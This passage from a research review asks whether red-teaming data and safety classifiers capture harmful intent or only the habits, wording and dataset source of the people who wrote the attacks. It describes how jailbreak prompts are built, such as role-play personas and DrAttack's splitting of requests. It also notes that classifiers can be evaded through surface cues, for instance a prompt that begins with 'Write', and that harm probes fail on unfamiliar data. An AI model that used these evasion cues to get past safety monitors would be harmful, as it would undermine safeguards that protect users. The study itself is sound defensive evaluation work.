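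The view also implies that attacks on an updated model teach more than the same number of attacks on a fixed one, and that the benefit extends to ordinary examples and to attacks nobody collected. Outsiders should then find the model harder to break, even with methods its red-teamers never used. If they get through easily with a simple change of wording, the rounds of attack have mostly taught the model about its own red-teamers. Machine-written attacks should help for the same reason as human ones, provided that the attacking system has to find something new whenever the target improves. A large fixed collection of machine-written prompts would not meet that condition, however varied its wording.

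## The view that the fault lies in the collection setup

A third view accepts that human-written attacks are narrow but attributes this mainly to the collection setup, not to the writers' personal styles. On this view, the narrowness comes from the instructions, the model that writers try to fool, the source of the harmless examples, or the limits of what anyone in the hiring pool would think of. If a developer replaced every writer and kept the rest of the project the same, the new attacks would therefore have much the same gaps and repetitions.

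Hiring more writers dilutes personal habits but not patterns that come from shared instructions, so the right fix depends on which is at fault. A writer-disjoint test can miss patterns that come from the instructions, because new writers on the same project will reproduce them. The model will do well on those writers' attacks, and the weakness will show only when outsiders attack. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by changing either the setup or the writers while keeping the other fixed.

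### Patterns in the instructions

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for copied patterns in 14 language datasets, most of them for question answering. They found the most common wording among the examples in each dataset's instructions, then counted how often it appeared in what the workers wrote. On average, that wording appeared in about 73% of the instruction examples and 61% of the collected data. In one part of MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, all three examples were "how long" questions, as were 88% of the workers' questions in the test set.

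One objection is that "how long" is just the natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues reply that similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching that task's instructions. They also ran a small experiment in which graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples.

| Task | Pattern | Examples shown | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of events | "how long" | 68% | 38% |
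| Working out who or what a passage refers to | "what is the name" | 32% | 8% |

This is the right kind of evidence because the instructions changed while the type of writer stayed the same. "How long" was common even without examples, which suggests that the objection is partly correct, but the examples seem to have made both patterns much more frequent. Only ten people took part, so the exact percentages mean little.

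Models do somewhat worse on questions that don't follow the pattern. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model T5 on six full datasets. The smaller one scored about 5 points lower on these questions, and the larger one 1.4 points lower. With another model, BART, the gap was about 5 points at both sizes, so using a bigger model doesn't reliably narrow it. Some of the gap may be due to these questions being harder.

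Red-teamers also copy from the instructions they are given. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 Koreans tried to make chatbots express a stereotype about graduates of universities outside Seoul. The researchers gave them optional prompt templates for six strategies, and most participants kept these open in another window as they worked. The most common strategy, giving the chatbot a prejudiced persona, appeared in 37 of the 82 attacks. One participant used role-play in five of eight attacks, changing the role from a job interviewer to a member of an online community to a blind date. The templates supplied the pattern and the participant made a habit of it, so the collection setup and the writer's habits can both explain the same prompts. The study had no group without templates, so it can't show how much role-play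 people would have used anyway.

### Changing only the instructions

Feffer and colleagues tested red-teaming instructions more systematically, using language models instead of human attackers. Their review of past exercises had identified thirteen ways that exercises and their instructions vary, including the instructions' length, use of examples and precision about the harm. Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm can differ in almost all of these ways.

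The experiment used five sets of instructions from real exercises, including Anthropic's and those of Kim and colleagues. A language model rewrote each set nine times, once for each combination of three types of harm (physical, psychological or loss of autonomy) and three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. For physical harm, the least specific version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most specific asked for instructions on how to make the poison ricin.

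The same language model then wrote 100 attacks for each version and revised them with a standard procedure that uses the target's replies. Across five target models, this produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
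| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |
| Detail about the target harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |

The averages for each level of detail hide differences between types of harm. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7%. Changing the type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

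One attacker wrote all of these prompts, so differences between writers cannot explain the results. The main patterns also held when a stronger model wrote the attacks. But the experiment deliberately varied only the type of harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in many other ways, so the evidence on the effects of examples and definitions is much weaker than a sample of 20,000 attacks would suggest.

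It is also unclear how far the results apply to people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm may trigger a model's tendency to refuse, which would not affect a human red-teamer in the same way. The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how varied they were or what a model would learn from them. A worked example might raise the success rate because the attacker keeps imitating it, which would make the instructions better for finding failures but worse for making training data.

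### The model under attack

The model in the loop can also narrow the data, because writers keep only the examples that fool it. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that this tends to concentrate the data on a few kinds of failure and can leave out skills that the task requires but the model already has. They were writing about test sets, where such gaps distort the scores, but ordinary examples can fill these gaps in training data.

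If writers mainly exploit one model's faults, their examples should teach a different model little. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) tested this on reading comprehension in *Beat the AI*. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote questions that one of three models would get wrong: the older network BiDAF, or the stronger BERT or RoBERTa. All three had been trained on SQuAD, a popular set of questions that crowdworkers wrote without trying to fool a model. The workers produced 10,000 training questions against each model.

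Bartolo and colleagues then trained fresh copies of RoBERTa on each set, and on 10,000 SQuAD questions for comparison. The scores below measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the right answer, where 100 is a perfect match.

| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD test | Test against BiDAF | Test against BERT | Test against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
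| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

The most informative results are in the last column, for questions written to fool RoBERTa. RoBERTa improved on these almost as much from training on questions that fooled BiDAF as from training on its own set. So the writers had found more than the weaknesses of a single model.

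The finding may still be specific to one project, since the workers for all three datasets came from the same marketplace and used the same interface, where they were instructed to avoid words from the passage. Tests on outside data make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Training on the BiDAF questions raised RoBERTa's score from 39.4 to 55.4 on DROP, another adversarial dataset, and from 62.8 to 66.9 on Natural Questions, whose questions come from real searches.

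The first column supports Bowman and Dahl. The stronger the model in the loop, the worse RoBERTa did on SQuAD's ordinary questions after training. The set written against RoBERTa also brought no gain on Natural Questions. But the loss on SQuAD disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the full SQuAD training set to the adversarial questions. They also found the adversarial questions more varied overall than SQuAD's, whereas Bowman and Dahl expect this kind of selection to reduce variety.

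Some of the questions had fooled the original models only because of the random starting point of their training. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data from a different random starting point. The new copies gave exactly the right answer to between 12% and 19% of the questions, all of which the original models had got wrong.

An experimenter could separate a model's blind spots from its writers' habits by having the same people write against different models. Their habits should stay the same, while what they attack should change with the model. Random assignment would make the comparison cleaner, and Kaushik and colleagues used it to compare people who wrote with and without a model to fool.

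### Where the harmless examples come from

Developers often take a safety classifier's harmless prompts from a different dataset than its attacks, so a prompt's source reveals its label. *SafeThinker* (2026) trains its classifier on 4,950 prompts from a collection of harmful requests and 6,000 from two collections of ordinary instructions and conversations. The two labels are nearly balanced, but no source supplies both. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's red-team attacks as harmful examples and AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, as harmless ones. Both sources also appear in the test data, so a classifier that had learned to tell the sources apart would be scored as if it had detected harm.

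The collection setup can introduce a misleading pattern even if no writer has a habit. Suppose 1,000 people write one attack each, and 1,000 harmless prompts come from a set of everyday instructions. If 30% of the harmless prompts but only 3% of the attacks begin with "Write", then 300 of the 330 prompts that begin with that word, or 91%, are harmless. A classifier trained on these prompts may learn to treat the word as a sign that a prompt is harmless, and an attacker could evade it more easily by starting with "Write".

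In the earlier example, removing the prolific writer's attacks broke the link between the stock phrase and the label. Here, removing any one writer changes almost nothing, because the link depends on the whole harmless collection. Hiring another thousand red-teamers wouldn't help either. The remedy is again to have the same people write both kinds of prompt, or at least to find attacks and harmless prompts that came from the same setting.

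In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) shows how easy it is to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. His collection combines datasets of attacks on language models with ordinary text such as office emails. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A classifier using a language model's internal features identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time.

But single-label sources can't be the whole problem. Fomin also examined five datasets that contain a reasonable mix of attacks and harmless prompts, and the classifier's accuracy on a dataset still fell by an average of 12.5 points when that dataset was left out of training. Datasets also differ in subject, type of attack and mix of labels, and any of these differences could contribute.

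A developer could check for this fault by asking newly hired people to write harmless prompts on the red-teaming site. The classifier can't have learned their personal styles from its training data. If it flags their prompts much more often than equally harmless ones from the usual source, it has probably learned to recognise the setting in which red-teamers write.

### Attacks that nobody thought of

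A dataset can be free of repetition and still lack whole kinds of attack. If a fraction q of people would think of a certain attack, and the writers are a random sample who work independently, the chance that none of n writers thinks of it is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If one person in a hundred would think of a particular attack, the chance that everyone in a group misses it is 82% for the 20 annotators in Vidgen and colleagues' hate-speech project and about 4% for Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers. None of Anthropic's workers asked for a malicious program, so it seems likely that fewer than one in a hundred people would have done so under those instructions.

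Hiring more people from the same pool doesn't help if nobody in it would think of the attack, because q in the formula is then zero. This is most likely for attacks that depend on a language, a profession or a particular experience.

Kim and colleagues' participants drew many of their attacks from their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some districts wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. The tutor asked a chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor and then disparages the tutor to a friend. The attacks relied on *jibangdae*, a derogatory Korean word for universities outside the capital. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were all in the United States, would have been very unlikely to write them.

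The participants rated 52 of their 82 attacks as successful. However, Kim and colleagues didn't ask other Koreans to attempt the same task, so we can't tell from the study how many of these attacks people without that experience would have thought of. Recruiting the targets of a stereotype also has a drawback, since the participants were significantly more distressed after the session than before.

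Organisations can leave such gaps even when they know that particular users could be harmed. Ren and colleagues report that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release, and they attribute this partly to resistance and inertia within organisations. Their interviewees were aged 20 to 35, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. A team like that would presumably struggle to anticipate how a chatbot might mislead a confused elderly person.

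Missing expertise leaves gaps that are more technical. One attack method, DrAttack, breaks a harmful request into pieces and hides them in an innocent-looking template. Ahmed and colleagues' filter normally blocks a prompt when it estimates at least a 25% probability of harm, but they had to lower the threshold to 3% to catch these attacks reliably. A threshold that low will probably block more legitimate prompts too. Ahmed and colleagues left attacks in other languages out of their evaluation.

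A model's low score against new writers could come from kinds of attack missing from its training data or from unfamiliar writing styles. To tell which, a developer could ask both the original writers and newcomers for two batches of attacks, one of familiar kinds and one of kinds absent from the training data. If style is the problem, the newcomers should succeed more often than the original writers even with familiar kinds of attack. If coverage is the problem, both groups should succeed more often with the new kinds, and at about the same rate.

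The developer could then describe the missing kinds of attack in the next round's instructions. But this works only if someone has already thought of them, and Parmar and colleagues' results suggest that writers would copy whatever examples came with the description.

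## Can a model recognise who wrote an example, and does it gain from that?

A model can exploit a writer's habits only if the text reveals something about who wrote it and that information helps predict the label. Researchers have tested both conditions on ordinary question-answering and inference data. One adversarial inference dataset also has a test with examples from writers who contributed none of the training data. Nobody seems to have published either kind of test for prompts that attack AI assistants, although suitable data are public.

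### Three experiments from 2019

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, three datasets with records of who wrote each example. The last two contain multiple-choice questions. OpenBookQA's writers each started from a scientific fact, and CommonsenseQA's asked about everyday knowledge. None of the writers of these three datasets was trying to fool a model.

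In the first experiment, Geva and colleagues trained BERT with and without a code for the writer at the start of every example.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share by the five most prolific | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2 | 56.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9 | 84.5 |

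Accuracy rose on all three datasets, though the rise on CommonsenseQA could easily be chance (p = 0.12). On each of the other two, the code removed about 9% of BERT's errors.

MultiNLI's workers normally wrote examples for every answer, so the code presumably helps BERT interpret the wording. If one worker uses "nobody" mainly in false sentences and another uses it whatever the answer, the word is a better clue to the answer in the first worker's examples.

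Developers don't normally give a model such a code, so the first experiment shows only that a model can gain from knowing the writer. The second tested whether a model can identify the writer from the text. For each example, BERT had to name one of the dataset's five most prolific writers or answer "other". On CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores for the five writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. Always naming the most prolific writer would score 0.29 for that person. BERT also scored about 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. It did worse on MultiNLI, with scores below 0.5, but even the most prolific writer there had produced under 10% of the examples.

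In the third experiment, Geva and colleagues ran writer-disjoint tests, holding out each of the five most prolific writers in turn and then five groups of five people who had written little. The figures below are BERT's accuracy on the held-out writers minus its accuracy on a random test set of the same size, in points. A negative figure means that BERT did worse on the unseen writers.

| Dataset | One prolific writer held out | Five occasional writers held out |
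|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −13.5 to +8.2 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MultiNLI | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Only OpenBookQA's occasional writers show a consistent pattern. Accuracy fell for all five groups, by 17 points on average. But the groups were tiny, and the 23-point drop comes from a test of about 44 questions. CommonsenseQA's groups were about as small, and their results varied so much between runs that the differences mean little.

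### Telling habit from difficulty

A model may do badly on a new writer's questions because they are hard, rather than because the writer is unfamiliar. To separate these explanations, Geva and colleagues replaced some of the training examples with an equal number from the held-out writer, then tested BERT on the rest of that writer's examples.

OpenBookQA's second most prolific writer wrote about 425 questions, and BERT scored 13.5 points lower on them than on a random test. Moving a tenth of them into the training set adds about 43 questions to about 5,000. That shouldn't make much difference if this person's questions are just hard, but it may be enough to close the gap if BERT is unfamiliar with the way this person writes.

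On both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, moving between 10% and 30% of a writer's examples into the training set raised BERT's accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points. This held for all five prolific writers, including those on whose questions BERT already scored above average. BERT was therefore learning something specific to each writer.

Some of what the model learned may have been subject matter. A favourite subject counts as a habit, but OpenBookQA's organisers supplied the facts its writers used, and training on one question could help a model answer another on a similar fact, whoever wrote them. Geva and colleagues also ran this check only on prolific writers. The largest drops were on questions by occasional writers, which may simply have been harder.

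On MultiNLI the same procedure changed very little, even though a tenth of the top writer's examples is nearly 4,000 sentences. BERT's accuracy therefore seems to vary between MultiNLI's writers mostly because some wrote harder examples. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model is less sensitive to any one writer because the dataset is large and the work was divided more evenly. MultiNLI has 380 writers, who produced more than 1,000 examples each on average, so the training data probably includes most of the ways a new writer would phrase a sentence. Adding the writer's code to the input still improved BERT's accuracy slightly, but BERT did well on new writers without it.

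Anthropic's red-teamers wrote about 120 attacks each on average, much closer to the 65 examples per writer in OpenBookQA and 84 in CommonsenseQA than to the 1,060 in MultiNLI. If the comparison holds, a safety classifier trained on their attacks might learn the habits of individual writers.

### How well current models recognise people

BERT had to train on the writers' examples and then choose from a short list. Current models can often name the author of a single text without a list, a web search or a writing sample, as Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 more than 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, and it named the reviewer of 55% of them. It also gave the username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

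A model's ability to name an author depends on having seen that person's writing before. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unknown to it. A model is therefore unlikely to identify a crowdworker who has published nothing. But a classifier can still exploit a writer's habits without a name, by detecting that some prompts resemble others in its training data. A prolific red-teamer provides hundreds of such prompts.

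Attack prompts may be harder to attribute than reviews because they are often short. In a smaller set of private reviews, Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write. Only two people wrote those summaries, so length may not fully explain the difference.

Desai and colleagues also found that having an AI model paraphrase a text only partly hides its author, because the content still contains clues. A developer who rewrites red-teamers' prompts before training on them would probably leave some of their habits in the data.

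### New writers in Adversarial NLI

The best evidence on adversarial data comes from the three-round inference project of Nie and colleagues, who used some workers' examples only for testing. The table gives accuracy on the full test set and on the part these workers wrote. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Adversarial training data | RoBERTa, full test | RoBERTa, kept-out writers | BERT, full test | BERT, kept-out writers |
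|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 33.7 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Round 1 | 35.8 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 43.7 | 41.4 | 44.6 | 43.2 |
| All three rounds | 53.7 | 49.7 | 50.5 | 46.3 |

With all three rounds, RoBERTa gained 20.9 points on the full test and 16.0 on the kept-out writers, so 77% of the improvement carried over to new writers. BERT gained 30.7 and 26.4 points, so 86% carried over.

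Nie and colleagues call the difference between the two tests "negligible" and conclude that their models don't rely too much on writing styles. That conclusion seems too generous, since nearly a quarter of RoBERTa's gain did not carry over to examples by new writers. But the result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial data mainly teach the quirks of individual writers.

Over these three rounds, the gap between new and familiar writers widened, though defenders of repeated attack would expect it to narrow. RoBERTa began about a point better on the writers kept out of training and ended four points worse. Some gap was bound to open, because no writer was familiar before adversarial training began, and three rounds may be too few for it to close.

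#### How firm is the three-quarters figure?

The full test includes the kept-out writers, so it understates how much the models improved on familiar ones. If the kept-out writers contributed a share s of the full test, RoBERTa's gain on familiar writers was:

(20.9 − 16.0s) / (1 − s)

Nie and colleagues don't report this share. If it was a quarter, the gain on familiar writers was 22.5 points, and 71% of it carried over. If it was half, the gain was 25.8 points, and 62% carried over. For BERT, 82% carried over in the first case and 75% in the second.

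The kept-out writers do not seem to have contributed more than others to the harder rounds, judging by BERT's scores before adversarial training. BERT scored zero on the first round's test, because that test contains only examples that had fooled it, and about 29% on each of the other two. Its 19.9% on the kept-out writers' examples implies that roughly 31% of those examples came from the first round, the same share as in the full test. This assumes that their later examples were about as hard for BERT as everyone else's.

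The split between the second and third rounds is unknown, but it can't explain the gap. Even if all the remaining examples came from the third round, the hardest, RoBERTa's scores on the separate rounds would predict 53.5% on the held-out writers, but it scored 49.7%. The same calculation for BERT predicts 49.5%, but it scored 46.3%.

RoBERTa's reported final score of 53.7% does not match its results on the three rounds, which average 55.0% when weighted by size. The same calculation reproduces the other full-test scores above. If 55.0% is used, the share that carried over falls from 77% to 72%.

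Choosing test examples that had all fooled an earlier model also lowers the starting scores, which is why BERT starts below chance. Part of BERT's rise may therefore just reflect the retrained model making different mistakes. Measuring gains from 33%, the score expected from guessing, avoids this problem. On that measure, about 76% of BERT's gain and 80% of RoBERTa's carried over to the writers kept out of training.

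#### What carried over

Success with new writers doesn't prove that a model has learned the task. Nie and colleagues also trained a version of RoBERTa on the workers' sentences alone, as Gururangan and colleagues had done with their classifier. Without adversarial data, it did no better than guessing. With all three rounds, it scored as follows:

| Test | Sentence only | Sentence and passage |
|---|---|---|
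| Round 1 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Round 2 | 46.3 | 48.9 |
| Round 3 | 42.8 | 44.4 |

Reading the passage added less than three points on the last two rounds, so much of the measured improvement could have come from clues in the wording. The held-out workers probably left many of the same clues as everyone else, because they used the same website, followed the same instructions and attacked the same models.

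Nie and colleagues attribute the small difference to the difficulty of the tests. They point out that RoBERTa scored about 86% on MultiNLI after training on adversarial examples alone. That is good evidence that models learn a fair amount of real inference from the data, even if we can't tell how much from the adversarial test scores.

### The gap in the evidence on attack prompts

The closest tests on safety data are the hate-speech studies by Arango and colleagues and by Vidgen and colleagues, in which models scored substantially lower on text by new writers. But abusive posts differ from prompts that attack an assistant.

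The closest work on attack prompts deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI system will read. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style within a document. On an artificial test set, it raised the F1 score of an existing system from 0.889 to 1.000. The detector can detect that a second person wrote part of a document, but it doesn't identify which attacks came from the same person. Earlier research on writing style in language-model security apparently only distinguished human text from machine text.

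*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) held out types of attack instead of people. Its detector was 100% accurate on a random tenth of the data, but 75.5% accurate when most of the test attacks belonged to three types missing from its training data. The prompts came from shared templates, so the random test mostly repeated what the detector had already seen. Testing on a random sample of red-teamers' prompts could similarly hide a model's dependence on particular writers.

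The data needed for a better test already exist. Anthropic's released attacks, which identify writers by number, would be enough. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger collection from a public contest in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send a message without its user's permission. It contains 208,095 different prompts, each with an anonymous team number. Abdelnabi and colleagues advise anyone training on the prompts to split them by team and contest phase, so that near-copies don't end up in both training and test data.

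### How to run the missing experiment

A researcher could start by repeating the recognition test on Anthropic's data, with the 50 or so people who wrote most of the attacks. The more important step is to train safety classifiers with and without each person's attacks and compare the results.

Suppose one red-teamer wrote 600 attacks. The researcher sets aside 100 of them for testing, along with 100 similar attacks by other people. One classifier trains on a dataset that includes the red-teamer's other 500 attacks. A second trains on the same dataset, except that 500 attacks by other people replace them. Both classifiers see the same harmless prompts. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

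| Training data | Red-teamer's attacks caught | Other people's attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| With the red-teamer's 500 attacks | 90% | 80% |
| With 500 replacements | 75% | 82% |

Including the red-teamer raised the catch rate by 15 points on that person's own attacks and lowered it by 2 on everyone else's. The benefit specific to the writer is therefore:

(90 − 75) − (80 − 82) = 17 points

If the red-teamer's attacks were only hard, both classifiers would catch fewer of them, and the result would be close to zero. If the attacks taught something generally useful, the catch rate would rise in both columns.

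The replacements have to match the red-teamer's attacks in topic, or the experiment can't separate the effect of removing a style from the effect of removing a subject. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), for example, 48 students produced 1,364 adversarial conversations. Each group was assigned to attack the model, its data or its infrastructure, so holding out one group's work could remove much of a subject along with the writers. In Anthropic's data, reviewers tagged the topics of only 1,000 conversations, but a language model could sort the rest using the writers' own descriptions of their attacks, which Anthropic also released.

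Length and success rate should match too, since Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much better than others at drawing out harmful answers. The researcher should also run the test twice, once with near-copies of the training attacks left in the test set and once with them removed. The difference would show how much of the benefit comes from templates and how much from subtler habits.

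With 100 attacks in each test and catch rates of around 80%, one writer's result would have a standard error of about 8 points. Averaging over 50 writers would reduce that to about one point, which is small enough to detect an effect of the size seen in Adversarial NLI.

The harmless prompts are a bigger problem. They would have to come from another source, because the original workers are anonymous and nobody can ask them for any. Both classifiers might then catch nearly every attack just by recognising the red-teaming site's style of prompt, and so show almost no difference in performance.

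A researcher could get around this by training the classifier to judge whether the assistant's answers were harmful. The writers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, so most prolific writers will have supplied examples of both outcomes. But the labels would depend on how strictly each writer judged success, and the classifier might learn that strictness instead of how the person writes.

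A cleaner version of the experiment needs a new dataset in which each person writes both attacks and harmless prompts on the same topics. Researchers could also use it to test whether the classifier wrongly flags a red-teamer's harmless prompts more often than other people's, which they can't do with attacks alone.

The email contest avoids the problem of matching topics, because almost every participant was trying to make the assistant send the same message. But its ID numbers identify teams, which average about two people. Teammates may share tricks but write quite differently, so holding out a team would mainly test for shared attack methods and only partly for personal style.

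## Do safety classifiers respond to intent or to wording?

Safety classifiers respond to both, but much of their apparent accuracy comes from wording and other signs of where a prompt originated. Nobody has published a test on prompts that attack assistants in which the test prompts and training prompts come from different writers. The closest evidence comes from experiments that leave a whole dataset out of the training data, and from experiments that change either a prompt's intent or its wording while keeping the other the same.

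### Leaving out a whole dataset

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, a researcher trains a classifier on every dataset but one, then tests it on the one left out. Ordinary cross-validation splits all the examples at random and tests on each part in turn, so the training data always includes other prompts from the same datasets as the test prompts.

Fomin compared the two methods on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. His classifiers are probes, simple programs that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The main probe uses numbers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

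Fomin scored the probes by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The main probe scored 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when its training data excluded the test dataset. This means it ranked the harmless prompt above the attack in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs from familiar datasets and 88 of every 1,000 from unfamiliar ones. Across the four models he tested in full, excluding the test dataset lowered the AUC by 0.080 to 0.165.

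Some of that fall may come from the way he combined the results. Each missing dataset required its own probe, and he pooled the scores of all of them. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUC drops even if each of them ranks prompts well. The accuracy on single datasets avoids this problem, and it also fell, though by very different amounts. (The two columns use different samples from each dataset.)

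| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Office emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
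| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The probe wrongly flagged under 1% of the Enron emails when it had trained on others like them, and 17% when it had not.

A classifier with a high AUC can also perform poorly in use, because a developer has to pick one score above which it flags a prompt. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set this threshold so that a detector called MTK would flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions. At the same threshold, MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false alarms under control, but the detectors then missed most attacks of some kinds, even where the AUC was high. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes one remedy, an evaluation called Gate AI that both leaves out one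 dataset at a time and fixes the threshold at a low rate of false alarms.

### Shortcuts inside the classifier

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find which cues depended on a single dataset. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into features that each ideally stand for one concept. These features revealed a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

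He then trained a safety classifier on the same features. It gives each feature a weight, which is large if the feature counts strongly towards calling a prompt an attack or harmless. For each feature j, he calculated how much of that weight survives when a dataset is missing:

r_j = min over i of w_j(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the feature's weight when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and w_j(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. The retention, r_j, is the smallest fraction of its weight that the feature keeps when any one dataset is left out. If a feature's weight is 4 with all the data and falls to 1 without the Enron emails, and no other omission lowers it further, its retention is 0.25.

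Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% were on Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google. The cut-off is a matter of judgment, and the Llama figure would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. Mosscap supplies nearly all the attempts to extract a password, so a feature that correctly detects such attempts could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is missing. Removing all 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts he identified cause the gap.

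The same redundancy may help explain why the standard remedies failed. Of the seven Fomin tried, one penalised the classifier for using information that reveals the source, several gave more weight to some datasets, labels or types of attack, and another deleted the shortcut features. The best improved the overall result by 0.7 points. The worst, which removed the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identify the datasets, lowered it by 1.75. That removal raised accuracy on the email contest's prompts by 21 points but lowered it by 34 on a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Removing random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a prompt's source therefore apparently also helps the classifier recognise attacks, so a developer can't simply delete it.

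### Keeping the wording and changing the intent

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the cues more directly. Their probes separated attacks from harmless instructions with over 98% accuracy when both came from familiar datasets. But a much simpler program that only counted words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, usually over 95%.

This shows that wording is enough to tell these datasets apart, but it doesn't prove that the probes rely on it. A classifier that identified harm perfectly would also score close to 100%.

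The results on unfamiliar datasets are harder to explain if a probe detects harm. One probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on a set called ForbiddenQuestions and on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions. It flagged 0.4% of the attacks in AdvBench and 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. One possible explanation is that the probe learned to treat questions as dangerous and commands as safe. AdvBench and Alpaca consist mainly of commands, while Dolly contains many questions.

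In a controlled test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each attack but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then reworded these harmless sentences. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. Every sentence in the last two columns is harmless, so a correct probe would flag none of them.

| Model | Original test | Harm removed, same structure | Harm removed, reworded |
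|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The Llama probe flagged 79% of the harmless sentences that kept the structure of an attack, but only 4% after the rewording. Neither version was harmful, so harm can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the instruction patterns of the attack datasets.

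The replacements may have exaggerated the effect. GPT-4o was instructed to choose harmless words that sounded or looked like the originals, and in one of its examples "laundering money" became "laundering clothes". Some of the resulting sentences were presumably odd and unlike anything in Alpaca, and rewording them would have made them more natural as well as changing their structure.

Wang and colleagues also tested trigger words, which are words or phrases that sound openly harmful and that a model may react to regardless of intent. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts containing them. But trigger words can't explain why the probes flagged the rewritten attacks, because GPT-4o had replaced those words. The probes must therefore have used at least two kinds of cue.

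### Keeping the intent and changing the wording

The reverse experiment keeps a request's harmful intent the same and varies how openly the wording shows it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) does this with 647 requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Two language models and two people checked that the three versions of each request had the same intent.

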